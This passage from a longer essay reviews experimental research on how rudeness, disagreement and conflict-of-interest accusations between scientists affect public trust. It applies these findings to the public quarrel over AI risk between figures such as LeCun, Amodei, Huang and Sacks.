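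Violating people's expectations also doesn't always change what they do. In *Call them COVIDiots*, an experiment on pandemic messages, intense language and personal attacks increased expectancy violation, but greater violation brought no significant linear change in compliance with the message.

If the explanation is right, an expert known for bluntness should lose less credibility with each insult than one known for courtesy. A sneer from Yoshua Bengio would surprise people more than one from LeCun. This inference is risky because it assumes that the audience knows both men's habits.

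### Inferred manipulative intent

An audience may instead take loaded language as a sign that the speaker is trying to manipulate them. A listener who notices that the wording is stronger than the facts require may conclude that the speaker wants to win more than to inform. He then doubts the speaker's honesty and goodwill, and then the speaker's information.

The best evidence for this comes from studies of overly positive language. In *Influence of Enthusiastic Language*, König and Jucks found that people rated a speaker who used enthusiastic language as more Machiavellian, or readier to manipulate others, and as less expert. They also rated his message as less credible. The effect on Machiavellianism was large. Language style accounted for about 19% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained, equivalent to a *d* of roughly 1. *Effects of Positive Language and Profession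 on Trustworthiness and Credibility*, an experiment with posts on a health forum, had a similar result. Readers found an author who used positive language more manipulative, less sincere and less benevolent than one who used neutral language, and believed his claims less.

Neither finding involves an insult. They make it plausible that people distrust any emotional language from a scientist, but anger and enthusiasm could work differently. People may think an enthusiastic speaker is selling something, while an angry speaker may seem less calculating because he appears to have lost his temper.

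*The Dr. House Effect* contains contrary evidence. In one of its experiments, participants thought that polite messages showed a stronger intent to persuade than impolite ones (5.65 against 4.88). People may expect someone who wants to manipulate them to be charming. Impoliteness also made non-experts seem more biased (*d* = 0.59), but it did not significantly change how biased experts seemed.

This explanation matters for AI because the experts' motives are already in dispute. People who have heard accusations that Amodei wants regulatory capture, or that LeCun is protecting his company, can easily use them to explain why one of them used such strong words. If people do infer motives from tone, an insult would therefore damage an expert's own credibility more when that expert has an obvious financial stake.

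### Psychological reactance

Psychological reactance is resistance to being pushed. It arises when people believe they are free to decide a question and a message threatens that freedom by telling them what to do or calling them stupid if they disagree. They get angry, think of counterarguments, and restore their sense of freedom by rejecting the advice. They may also turn against the adviser.

In *It's Global Warming, Stupid*, Yuan tested this explanation alongside expectancy violation in an experiment on climate change with 423 participants. The more aggressive style was more likely to trigger both reactions. The two explanations are compatible, because a person can be surprised by a scientist's rudeness and also resent being told what to do.

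Reactance explains responses to an insulting demand better than responses to a quarrel between experts, because a demand such as "Vaccinate your children, idiots" instructs readers to do something, while an insult such as "Amodei is deluded" does not. If the explanation carries over to AI, reactance should be strongest when an expert mocks the public for ignoring the danger, or for believing in it, and then demands support for a law. It should be weakest when two researchers trade insults over how to interpret an experiment, though people might still dislike the researchers for other reasons.

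### Weaknesses in the evidence

*The Dr. House Effect* is the most direct challenge to the view. Across its three experiments, experts were more persuasive when they were impolite, while politeness mainly raised the credibility of people without expertise. At least one of the experiments was small, with about 78 participants split between four versions, so its estimates are imprecise. The finding also concerns persuasion, and Schmid and Werner found that hostility has only small to trivial effects on persuasion. An expert could lose trust and still persuade, but a consistent advantage for rude experts is hard to reconcile with Yuan's finding that readers thought the rude scientist's article less convincing. The two sets of experiments may have used different kinds of rudeness. Curt medical advice can sound like the confidence of a busy expert in a way that an insult like "idiots" cannot.

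The experiments that favour the view are also not fully independent of one another. Jucks co-wrote both of the debate experiments, and Yuan worked on all of the blog experiments. Researchers who share methods and questionnaires can repeat the same mistake. Yeo and colleagues worked separately, but they studied satire.

The studies mostly used convenience samples, people who were easy to recruit. Tkotz and colleagues used lectures and Facebook groups to recruit trainee teachers, who already knew something about educational research. Yuan recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and excluded anyone who could not recall the author's position. This exclusion is sensible for an experiment, but it leaves out the inattentive readers who make up much of a real audience. Yuan also told participants they were helping to assess someone's writing, which would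 make almost anyone pay more attention to style.

The speakers were unknown or invented, which probably exaggerates how much an insult damages the attacker's credibility. Someone who has never heard of Alex Johnson has little to judge him by except his tone. In an invented model with invented numbers, a reader's opinion of an expert is the average of everything the reader knows about him, with each item scored from 1 to 7. An insult scored 2 lowers the average from 5 to 4.25 if the reader knows three other things, each scored 5, but only to 4.90 if the reader knows thirty. Many people who follow the AI dispute know a good deal about LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, and have already taken a side. Their loyalties, and whether the other man was uncivil first, will also affect how they react.

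Participants usually saw one message and rated it within minutes. In Yuan's vaccine experiment, the whole survey took about ten minutes. Such ratings can't show whether the penalty lasts a week. A reader might forget the insult and remember the argument, or the reverse, since insults are memorable.

Some evidence about familiar people does point in the same direction. Yuan reviews studies in which students who found their own teachers verbally aggressive also rated them as less likable, trustworthy, caring and competent. But students who dislike a teacher for other reasons may be quicker to call that teacher aggressive. PsyPost's *Study suggests politicians incivility on social media tends to backfire* (2023) describes research by Matthew Feinberg and Jeremy Frimer, who compared the incivility of Donald Trump's and Joe Biden's tweets with the number of followers each man gained the next day.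 They concluded that incivility tends to backfire. Unlike the experiments, their data cover famous speakers, repeated exposure and real behaviour. However, follower gains measure interest, not trust, and politicians may tweet rudely on days when the news is already going against them.

The explanations differ most in what they predict about repeated insults. If people average what they know about an expert, each insult lowers his rating further. In the invented example, thirty insults alongside the thirty good facts would bring it down to 3.5. If people penalise only what surprises them, each new insult should lower his rating less than the last, until they expect him to be rude and stop penalising him for it. To find out which explanation is closer to the truth, researchers would have to show the same people the same rude expert several times over some weeks.

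## The view that attacks lower trust in the target

On this view, an expert who attacks a rival often damages the rival's reputation more than his own, because most people cannot judge the evidence for themselves and take an attack as a sign that something is wrong with the target or his work. An expert may therefore accept some damage to his own reputation.

### Charges against the person and flaws in the evidence

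The best support comes from Barnes and colleagues, who tested six kinds of attack on scientists such as the fictitious Dr. Martinez. They ran the experiment on 439 students and then repeated it with 199 American adults aged 23 to 83. The claims, such as one about Dr. Martinez's foot powder, were invented or obscure so that participants wouldn't already have firm opinions. Participants rated each claim from 1 (strongly favor) to 6 (strongly oppose) and were told to judge whether it was true, ignoring what they thought of the researcher.

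The researchers calculated the average rating of each claim when it appeared alone, then how far ratings moved from that average when an attack followed. For example, one claim averaged 3.03 alone, so a participant who rated it 4 after reading an attack had shifted 0.97 points towards opposition. The table gives the average shifts, with the effect size (here the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts) in brackets.

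| What participants read | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 (0.44) | 0.57 (0.39) |
| The scientist fabricated data for this study | 0.70 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| The scientist fabricated data for an earlier paper | 0.79 (0.58) | 0.93 (0.65) |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.58) |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with very low standards | 0.07 (0.05) | 0.07 (0.06) |
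| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | 0.15 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.08) |

A conflict of interest and fraud in an unrelated paper each did about as much damage as a flaw in the evidence. Barnes and colleagues had expected the flaw in the evidence to do more damage than any purely personal charge. The differences among the top four rows were not statistically significant in either group. The two charges of incompetence had no detectable effect.

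None of these attacks contained rude words, so the study tests the content of an attack, not its tone. Participants also saw no attacker. They read the charges as plain facts, and they were right to take them into account if the charges were true. When an AI expert accuses a rival, the audience can suspect the accuser too, so the rival probably loses less trust.

The researchers explain the pattern by dividing trust into ability, benevolence and integrity. Charges of fraud or a conflict of interest cast doubt on benevolence and integrity, which may matter more to readers than ability does. But the charges of incompetence may have failed because, as worded, they were weaker. A National Science Foundation ethics team had found the fraud, while the sloppiness was only the opinion of "many" colleagues. Readers who learned that Dr. Martinez had a weak degree also knew that the University of Oklahoma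 had hired him.

If the researchers' explanation is right, David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture should hurt trust in Dario Amodei more than Yann LeCun's insult to his judgment does. This prediction applies an experiment about foot powder to a dispute about AI, and LeCun's insult is also much ruder than anything in the experiment.

An accusation that a scientist fabricated data discredits both the scientist and the evidence, yet it did no more damage than an accusation that the study lacked a control group. Barnes and colleagues suggest that once one attack has destroyed a reader's trust, a second can do little more harm. A critic who has already shown that an AI experiment is badly designed may therefore gain nothing by adding that its author is motivated by money.

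### Why an attack counts as evidence

A reader who has only an expert's word for a claim needs to consider how likely the expert would be to make it if it were false. Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, point out that traditional ways of evaluating arguments ignore the reliability of the source. They favour a Bayesian approach, in which people revise probabilities as evidence comes in:

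$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{expert says it, if true})}{P(\text{expert says it, if false})}$$

As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks a new AI model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. An expert says it is dangerous. The reader believes this expert would call a dangerous model dangerous 90% of the time and a safe model dangerous 10% of the time. The ratio of these two probabilities is 9, so the reader's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous rises from 50% to 90%.

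Then a critic reveals that the expert sells safety tests. The reader thinks the expert would raise the alarm 60% of the time even if the model were safe, so the ratio falls to 1.5 and the estimate to 60%. If the reader decides that the expert would say the same thing whatever the facts, the ratio is 1 and the estimate returns to 50%. It doesn't fall below 50%, because an accusation can cancel an expert's testimony but gives no reason to believe the opposite.

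Barnes and colleagues' results roughly fit this. For the claim that averaged 3.03 on its own, a shift of 0.6 would raise the rating to about 3.6, close to the neutral midpoint of 3.5. Participants seem to have stopped believing the claim without coming to believe it was false.

People also reason this way outside experiments. *Contested science communication* (2025), a study of newspaper articles and the comments beneath them, describes readers who portray a scientist negatively and give that as their reason for rejecting the science. The survey *They never appear on TV* (2025) asked people in South Africa and Germany what makes a scientist in the public eye trustworthy. Some suspected such scientists of hiding the truth for political reasons, and one wrote that these scientists "usually push government agendas". A few distrusted scientists simply for being visible. These individual remarks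 don't show how common such suspicion is.

### Insults under a scientist's post

The safety tests example involves a relevant fact, but many insults contain none. People might still assume that only a dubious scientist would provoke them. Egelhofer, Seeger and Binder (2024), in *The effects of witnessing harassment of scientists on public perceptions of science*, tested such insults on 1,246 German internet users. Each participant saw two social media posts in which invented scientists linked to interviews about their research. For half the participants, two anonymous comments appeared under each post. One asked which "fake university" the scientist had graduated from, and the other said that someone so ugly should not be allowed a social media account.

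| Rating out of 5 | No comments | Insulting comments | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the scientists who posted | 3.65 | 3.39 | 0.32 |
| Acceptance of a claim by one of them | 3.27 | 3.35 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Trust in scientists in general | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.03 (not significant) |

A *d* of 0.32 means that if we picked one person at random who saw the insults and one who didn't, the one who didn't would trust the scientists more about 59% of the time. That is a modest loss, but it came from only four anonymous comments with almost no content. Chinn and Hart also found that attacks in a news story lowered trust in the scientists attacked.

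The two findings of no effect are unusually informative because the sample was large. Both 95% confidence intervals lie entirely between −0.2 and 0.2, so the data rule out even effects that researchers conventionally call small. But the result for the claim has a weakness, because participants read the claim (that rising carbon dioxide levels threaten human nutrition) later in the questionnaire, not beside the insults. An insult directly under a claim might have a larger effect.

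The finding for scientists in general may combine two opposite reactions. In a mediation analysis, people who lost trust in the two scientists also trusted scientists as a group less, which lowered general trust by about 0.12 points. The insults also raised general trust by about the same amount in some other way. This increase appeared only among participants who saw posts by women, and the researchers suggest that people felt sympathy and became more supportive of the profession. The evidence for this is thin because only the scientists' names indicated their gender, and about a third of those who saw the women's posts did not later identify the posters as women.

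Trust fell more among people with strong science-related populist attitudes, meaning the belief that an academic elite ignores ordinary people and conspires with politicians. People one standard deviation above average on these attitudes lowered their ratings by 0.38 points, compared with 0.17 for those one standard deviation below. Men also lowered their ratings more than women did (0.40 against 0.16). By analogy, insults aimed at AI researchers should lower trust most among people who already resent technology experts, although nobody in this experiment read about AI.

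Egelhofer and colleagues dropped 1,645 people for failing attention checks, more than they kept, so their results describe careful readers. They also compared insults with the absence of comments rather than with polite criticism, which might have lowered trust just as much.

Nowak and Krämer showed each of 301 German participants three Twitter profiles of invented experts who had posted about the long-term effects of COVID-19. The comment under each post was neutral, disagreed calmly, or disagreed angrily ("What a mess!"). On average, the kind of comment made no significant difference to how credible participants found the posts or how trustworthy they found the experts.

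These comments, however angry, rejected what the expert said without attacking the expert. Nowak and Krämer conclude that negativity does little harm unless it targets the scientist's work or motives. Their study was too small to settle the matter. With about 100 people for each kind of comment, a simple comparison would detect a loss of trust as large as the one Egelhofer and colleagues found only about 60% of the time.

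They also had some experts cite studies and others tell stories about a patient, friend or relative. Under an angry comment, readers rated the experts who cited studies higher than those who told stories, both for integrity (5.80 against 5.43 out of 7) and for expertise (6.24 against 5.85). The experts who cited studies also scored higher for integrity under an angry comment than under a neutral one (5.80 against 5.40). These differences only just reached significance, and the researchers made many comparisons. If they are real, an AI researcher who cites an experiment is better protected against an angry reply than one who only describes his fears.

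### Which criticisms hurt most

Gierth and Bromme (2020), in *Attacking science on social media*, kept the tone roughly constant and varied what critics objected to. They made up Facebook posts in which a science page reported a study's finding on homeopathy, genetically modified food, crime by refugees or childhood vaccines. The top comment on each post said that readers could not take the study seriously and gave one of four reasons. On the homeopathy post, the reasons were that the researchers did not know the subject, that drug companies funded them, that they had used the wrong methods, and that the field was too complex.

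The 144 participants in the first study, mostly students, agreed most with the comments about complexity, followed by those about methods and motives, and least with those about incompetence. The order was the same in a second study with 160 participants. This fits the finding of Barnes and colleagues that calling a scientist incompetent has little effect.

In both studies, readers rated the researchers' integrity lowest when a commenter had accused them of a conflict of interest, although this rating differed significantly from only one of the other three in each study. The kind of comment made no difference to the researchers' perceived expertise. Readers apparently took the accusation as a reason to doubt the researchers' honesty but not their knowledge.

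The first study found no difference in how credible the finding seemed after each comment. In the second study, the commenter had the title "Dr." and wrote on a page open only to scientists, and the comment about complexity left the finding significantly less credible than the one about incompetence did. A critic's credentials may therefore make the content of the criticism matter more. The comparison is weak, though, because the studies had different participants, and a significant result in only one of them does not prove that the two differ.

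This suggests that, in the AI dispute, an expert could weaken a warning more by saying nobody can forecast something as complicated as advanced AI than by calling the forecaster a fool. The first criticism is also easier to defend, and the critic can make it without being rude.

Every post in Gierth and Bromme's studies had a critical comment, so the studies rank the criticisms but can't show how much harm any of them did. The kind of comment had no effect on whether participants agreed with the finding, whereas the charges in the experiments by Barnes and colleagues changed belief considerably. Gierth and Bromme suggest that this is because their participants read the charge as a stranger's opinion rather than a fact. The comments were also vague, and participants already had opinions about vaccines and refugees, which predicted every rating better than the comments did.

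Participants also found accusations about motives more convincing when the topic was vaccines or homeopathy than when it was genetically modified food or refugee crime. The researchers think this is because the drug industry's interests are well known. AI companies are at least as prominent as drug companies, so accusations of financial motives should also be easy to believe in the AI dispute, whichever side makes them.

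### When a motive accusation is relevant

An accusation can lower trust in its target even if it is unfair. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91% of anti-vaccine websites allege widespread conflicts of interest in medicine, and readers of these sites usually have no way to check the allegation.

By the Bayesian formula, an accusation about motive is relevant if the audience is relying on the speaker's word and the motive would lead him to make the same claim even if it were false. The accuser also needs some evidence of the motive, such as a record of payments from a company. An accusation that the speaker secretly wants fame is mostly guesswork.

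A motive accusation becomes a fallacy when the audience could check the argument itself. LeCun's AI company is irrelevant to whether OpenAI's sandboxes were leaky, but it is somewhat relevant to his assurance that AI won't cause extinction, to the extent that people accept that assurance on his authority. It is also a fallacy to conclude that a claim is false because the person making it profits from it, since people with something to sell are often right.

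Lillo-Unglaube and colleagues describe experiments in which people judged direct abuse to be the least reasonable kind of personal attack and the *tu quoque* charge to be less unreasonable. But people can mistake abuse for a legitimate question about authority. In one example, a museum curator says that a renovated building is safe, and a journalist replies that a curator may know about art but not about the safety of buildings. Participants rated replies like this as neither reasonable nor unreasonable, even though the curator had not asked anyone to trust him as an expert. Telling Steven Pinker that a psychologist can't understand neural networks would be a similar move if his argument did not depend on his credentials.

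Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that biases, especially unconscious ones, can make ad hominem attacks seem effective even to people who recognise that the attacks are irrelevant to the argument.

### Companies that warn and companies that reassure

One of the most common charges in the AI dispute is that a company warns of danger to get regulation that favours it. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports that in August Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. The next month, the Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) made the charge politely, asking for "a modicum of skepticism" about the motives of a man with so much money at stake. The charge resembles the conflict-of-interest accusation that was so effective in the study by Barnes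 and colleagues, and a mild tone would not make it harmless.

The charge makes claims about Amodei's sincerity and the effect of the rules, and it often implies that the danger is not real. Each of these needs different evidence. On sincerity, Alexander points to people who gave the same warnings against their own interests. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. A person is unlikely to risk that much to say something he doesn't believe, though he may still be mistaken.

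Alexander also writes that in 2017, while at OpenAI, Amodei hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed that AI labs form a coalition to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did not understand how this would help the company beat its competitors. So Amodei seems to have favoured limits on competition before Anthropic existed, and at least one colleague saw no commercial advantage in them. This rests on Hedley's memory, but it is more relevant to the charge than evidence that Amodei feared AI.

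Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to propose regulation that slows the leading companies and helps smaller ones. He said that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. Anyone can check that description against the text of a bill and judge the effect of the rules from it, so Amodei's motives hardly matter.

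Kahn grants that large firms find it easier to comply with regulation, but he notes that San Francisco has food safety laws and more than 3,000 restaurants. His example shows that a rule can favour large firms somewhat and still be worth having. It is weaker evidence of how many AI companies would survive regulation, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a leading AI model.

None of this settles whether AI is dangerous. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) argues that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not be left to design it. A person can believe that the danger is real and also that the companies would write the rules to suit themselves.

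The opposite charge is that a company denies danger to protect its business. Jensen Huang of Nvidia put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%. Hong (2026), in *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons*, reports that Huang also attributed hidden motives to AI leaders who warn of one. His conclusion that they must have such motives depends on his certainty that there is no danger. If the danger might be real, they might simply be worried, so the accusation assumes the point in dispute.

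Huang has an obvious interest of his own, since a slowdown in AI development would probably reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) describes a split that roughly follows business interests. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic want a slowdown, while Nvidia and supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are much less keen. Someone who discounts one side's statements because of its interests should discount the other side's too.

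The public need not discount both sides' claims equally for self-interest. A chip seller would probably deny the danger whether or not it existed, so his denial is very weak evidence. Companies seldom say that their own product might kill everyone, and doing so can lose them money. Kahn reports that the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI, which has fed opposition to new data centres. If Baker is right, the warnings hurt Anthropic's business as well as helping it. But the harm from public hostility is spread across all AI companies, while only a few would benefit from strict rules. A warning from Anthropic is therefore probably somewhat better evidence than a reassurance from Nvidia, but neither is worth much without a supporting argument.

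Huang begins to make a substantive argument in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings* (2026), where he says that predictions of human extinction within a few years are not based on science. People can check this claim by examining the grounds for those predictions, and whether he is right does not depend on what he sells.

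## The view that quarrels harm experts who take no part

Most AI researchers have never insulted a rival in public, and few ever appear in the news, but other experts' quarrels may still damage their reputations. Someone who hears Yann LeCun call Dario Amodei deluded might conclude that AI experts, or even scientists, are unreliable in general.

### How distrust could spread

People sometimes judge a whole profession by one member. In *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments*, Nauroth, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2015) quote a YouTube commenter who calls a researcher studying violent video games a "pseudo-scientist" and says "the majority of social scientists are flimsy". But they also found that people who strongly identified as gamers were especially likely to attack such research in public, so the commenter may have disliked the finding first and then looked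 for faults in the profession.

How far distrust spreads should depend on how many other experts a person can think of. Suppose that someone's trust in AI researchers is the average of his trust in those he has heard of, and that a quarrel lowers his trust in each of two researchers by 0.4 points (an invented figure). His trust in the group falls by 0.2 points if he has heard of four researchers, but by only 0.02 if he has heard of forty. Most people can name very few AI researchers but have come across many scientists, doctors and science teachers, so a quarrel about AI should reduce trust in AI research more than trust in science as a whole.

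Two earlier results fit this reasoning. Insults under two scientists' posts did not lower trust in scientists in general, and a rude dispute did not make educational research seem less useful to trainee teachers.

### Scientists who disagree, politely or rudely

A quarrel contains both disagreement and rudeness, and either could cause the harm. Chinn and Hart (2022), in *Can't You All Just Get Along?*, separated the two. In late 2019 they showed 1,995 Americans news stories about real scientific findings on topics that were not politically charged. In each story, an invented scientist who had not worked on the research commented on it. One version reported that a large majority of researchers agreed with the finding. A second said that the finding was controversial and that other studies contradicted it. The third described the same controversy, but the scientist also called the research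 a "garbage study" and its authors idiots who were "clearly just writing nonsense".

Van Witsen, in *Scientists behaving badly*, describes the results:

| | Agreement | Civil disagreement | Disagreement with insults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the study's authors and the commenter | Highest | Lower | Lowest |
| Trust in scientists and the scientific method | Highest | Lower | As low as for civil disagreement |
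| Attention to the story | Highest | Lower | Lower |

The insults somewhat reduced trust in the people in the quarrel, including the scientist who made them. Trust in scientists in general fell with any disagreement, and the insults did not detectably lower it further. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a modest further drop. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 665 people, and a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the civil and the insulting version would have reached significance about 95% of the time. A difference of 0.1 would have done so only about 45% of the time, so insults might still slightly reduce trust in scientists in general.

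Every version included the comment, so it is hard to say whether disagreement lowered trust or agreement raised it. In the disagreeing versions, readers also learned that other studies contradicted the finding. That is a good reason to doubt the finding, but much less reason to doubt the scientific method, which depends on scientists checking each other's work. Chinn and Hart suspect that people mistake disagreement for failure because they don't see most scientific debate and judge it by the loudest cases.

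Chinn offered a more sympathetic explanation to The Badger Herald, a student newspaper. She said people reasonably dislike basing decisions on disputed information, so they may "wait and see" which side wins and ignore the subject until then. In the AI dispute, such waiting would hurt those who want Congress to pass new rules soon, because they need the public to act before the experts agree, but it would not hurt opponents of new rules.

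Chinn and Hart expected conflict to attract attention, as it does in politics, but found the opposite. Chinn thinks this is because their topics were not political. AI risk is now a matter for Congress and the White House, so a quarrel about it could attract readers, as political fights do, and expose more people to whatever harm it causes.

### Politicians who disagree, politely or rudely

The same comparison gave a nearly opposite result in politics. Skytte (2020), in *Dimensions of Elite Partisan Polarization*, had Americans read about a congressional debate on either oil and gas drilling or letting private firms run air traffic control. The text described the parties as either mildly or sharply divided and, independently, quoted leading members of both parties either praising their opponents ("good and honest people") or insulting them ("bad people who can't stop lying").

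Skytte's online appendices give the effects on scales from 0 to 1, pooled across two experiments:

| | Sharp division instead of mild | Insults instead of praise |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in politicians | 0.000 | −0.063 |
| Gap between Democrats' and Republicans' opinions on the issue | +0.111 | −0.018 (not significant) |
| Gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other | +0.060 | +0.064 |

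A fall of 0.063 equals a *d* of about 0.27. The estimated effect of sharp division is about zero, with a narrow 95% confidence interval of about −0.02 to 0.02. In politics, then, rudeness lowered general trust and further disagreement did not. Chinn and Hart instead found that disagreement lowered general trust and that rudeness made no further difference.

People may expect different things of politicians and scientists. Parties exist to offer voters a choice, so a divided Congress is no surprise, but many people look to science for a single answer and are disappointed when scientists disagree.

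The experiments also differ in ways that make their results conflict less than they seem to. Even in Skytte's mild version, participants read that large numbers of politicians were on both sides of the issue, so no participant read about agreement. His finding of no effect means that sorting an existing disagreement along party lines did no further harm to trust, which leaves open whether disagreement itself does harm. He also compared insults with praise, so part of the effect he found for insults could be trust that the compliments added. In a pretest with 101 people, the insults scored between 0.84 and 0.92 on a scale from very polite (0) to very rude (1), while the compliments scored 0.20 or less.

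The most important difference for AI is who insulted whom. In Chinn and Hart's stories, one scientist insulted the researchers behind one study, and other scientists were clearly bystanders. In Skytte's, leaders of each party insulted the other party's side of the debate, so few politicians were bystanders. Trust in politicians fell partly because politicians in general were giving and receiving the insults. When both sides were rude, readers rated even their own party lower (by 0.050), although the other party's rating fell more (by 0.114).

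The AI dispute includes insults to individuals and to groups. LeCun's "deluded" was aimed at one man and resembles the insult in Chinn and Hart's experiment. His remark that effective altruists in AI labs suffer from paranoia covers a whole group, as does the label "doomer cult". If the findings of these experiments apply to the AI dispute, an insult to a group should hurt more of the people who took no part in the quarrel, because the audience has no reason to regard them as bystanders.

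Politeness would therefore protect the quarrelling experts more than it would protect their field. If Amodei and LeCun stopped insulting each other, they would still disagree about whether AI might kill everyone, and Chinn and Hart's results suggest that this disagreement alone would reduce public trust in scientists. Some of this loss of trust may be unavoidable, because hiding a real disagreement would mislead people. How much of it is deserved depends on how divided experts are overall, and a quarrel between two of them is poor evidence of that.

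### Rude comments under a balanced article

Rudeness might also change what people think of a technology. Anderson, Brossard and colleagues tested this in *The “Nasty Effect”* (2014), using nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small particles and structures. In an interview carried by the radio station WFDD, Brossard said they worked with a science writer on a balanced story about the risks and benefits of nanosilver. A representative sample of more than 1,000 Americans read the story, some with civil reader comments underneath and others with uncivil ones, which Brossard described as "quite tame".

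The uncivil comments pushed readers' opinions of the risk further apart, depending on how much the readers already supported nanotechnology and how religious they were. Anderson and colleagues had expected this because few people knew much about nanotechnology. They reasoned that readers who meet hostility on an unfamiliar subject may rely on their existing values instead of weighing the information in the article.

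A polarising effect need not change the average. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that supporters rate a risk at 3 out of 10 after civil comments and opponents rate it at 7. If uncivil comments move them to 2.5 and 7.5, the average stays at 5, but the two groups are further apart. The nasty effect is therefore a different harm from a general loss of trust, and comparing only averages would not reveal it.

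*Toxic Talk*, a follow-up by the same research team, extends the idea beyond the technology itself and argues that uncivil comments can also damage people's view of the media. It cites evidence that online incivility makes people think society is more polarised. On this view, a quarrel among readers would harm a news outlet that took no part in it.

Skytte's results are evidence against a general nasty effect. Politicians' insults did not push Democrats and Republicans further apart on drilling or air traffic control, though sharper disagreement between the parties did. Rudeness may polarise opinion mainly on subjects where people don't yet know which side their own group takes, as was the case with nanosilver and probably with AI risk a few years ago. As politicians take sides on AI, their positions should affect people's opinions more, and the tone of the debate should affect them less.

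The nasty effect was also found in conditions quite different from a dispute between experts. The rude comments came from ordinary readers, and Anderson and colleagues measured opinions about risk, not trust in scientists. An insult from Geoffrey Hinton might influence readers more than one from an anonymous commenter, or they might pay less attention to his tone because they can also judge him by his reputation.

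### Accusations against scientists as a group

If insulting a whole group harms more people, accusations against all scientists should do the most damage. Hameleers and Van der Meer (2021), in *The Scientists Have Betrayed Us!*, describe such accusations as a populist tactic. The speaker blames scientists as part of a "corrupt" elite, which may make people cynical about science.

Egelhofer (2023) studied politicians who attack scientists and journalists, including by accusing them of spreading disinformation, and found only limited effects. The accusations made only people with strong anti-elitist attitudes less inclined to believe the scientific information under attack. These people also found the politicians who made the accusations more trustworthy and authentic.

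This suggests that when David Sacks and his allies call the AI safety movement a well-financed cult, they mostly affect people who already distrust elites, and gain credibility with those people. Most other people would hardly change their minds about AI researchers. A prominent researcher who made the same charge against his own field might do more harm, because the audience would assume he had seen it firsthand. The attackers Egelhofer studied were all politicians, so her results can't confirm this.

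The overall level of trust in science also makes severe harm seem less likely. Politicians, commentators and other scientists have attacked scientists for years, yet van der Meer and Hameleers write in *Science and the crisis of trust* that science is still among the most trusted actors in society. But trust might have been higher without the attacks, and AI researchers, many of whom work for companies, may be trusted less than other scientists.

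### When a bystander gains

A quarrel could also make an outsider look better. The best evidence comes from elections. For *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari worked in 2015 with a candidate for mayor of Cava de' Tirreni, an Italian town of about 55,000 people. His volunteers went door to door in 36 of the town's 55 electoral precincts. They promoted his plans in half of these, chosen at random, and criticised the incumbent's record in the other half, with leaflets about waste, high taxes and "too much old politics".

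The criticism mostly helped another challenger, who was not involved. His share of the vote was 3.7 percentage points higher in the precincts that heard the attack than in those that heard the positive message (about 31.3% against 27.6%). The attacker and the incumbent both did slightly worse, but those differences could be due to chance. The size of the gain is also uncertain because there were only 36 precincts. It fell to 2.7 points once the researchers adjusted for the previous election's results and other differences between precincts.

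Voters may have had a tactical reason. The attacker finished a distant third, so someone whom he had turned against the incumbent might have backed the challenger with a better chance of winning. To rule this out, Galasso and colleagues ran an online experiment about an invented town, Castelgufo, and told participants that all the candidates had similar chances. The candidates, played by actors, were all married men in their forties with children and no party. Two of them, the incumbent Baldi and the challenger Vanni, always gave a positive message. The other challenger, Landi, either did the same, criticised Baldi calmly, or made the same criticism while shouting and pounding the table. The 1,520 participants in this race then chose a mayor:

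| | Landi is positive | Landi attacks calmly | Landi attacks aggressively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baldi (target) | 35% | 30% | 31% |
| Landi (attacker) | 29% | 17% | 15% |
| Vanni (bystander) | 36% | 53% | 54% |

Vanni gained 17 points without taking part. Almost all of this gain came from the content of Landi's attack, and an aggressive tone made no significant further difference. Tone mattered much more when only Baldi and Landi were running. Landi's share fell from 54% to 46% when he attacked calmly and to 32.5% when he attacked aggressively. Perhaps most voters who dislike attacks will leave the attacker after even a calm one if there is a third candidate, but will switch to the incumbent only after an aggressive one if there isn't.

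The attack also made more people think Landi was ideologically extreme. In the three-way race, 9% of participants thought so when he was positive and 21% when he attacked calmly, although he had said nothing ideological. An AI expert who criticises a rival's record may likewise make his own view of the danger seem more extreme than it is.

These results do not contradict Chinn and Hart's, because a vote shows which candidate a voter prefers, not how much the voter trusts him. Suppose a voter rates Baldi 6, Vanni 5.5 and Landi 5 out of 10. An attack lowers Baldi to 5 and Landi to 4, and general disgust with politics lowers Vanni to 5.2. Vanni's rating has fallen, but it is now the highest, so he gets the vote. A bystander can therefore lose some of the public's trust and still become the most trusted, as long as he loses less than the people who are fighting.

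Something like this happened in the harassment experiment by Egelhofer and colleagues. The insults widened the gap, from 0.04 points to 0.32, between trust in scientists in general and trust in the two scientists who had posted.

### What an outside expert would need

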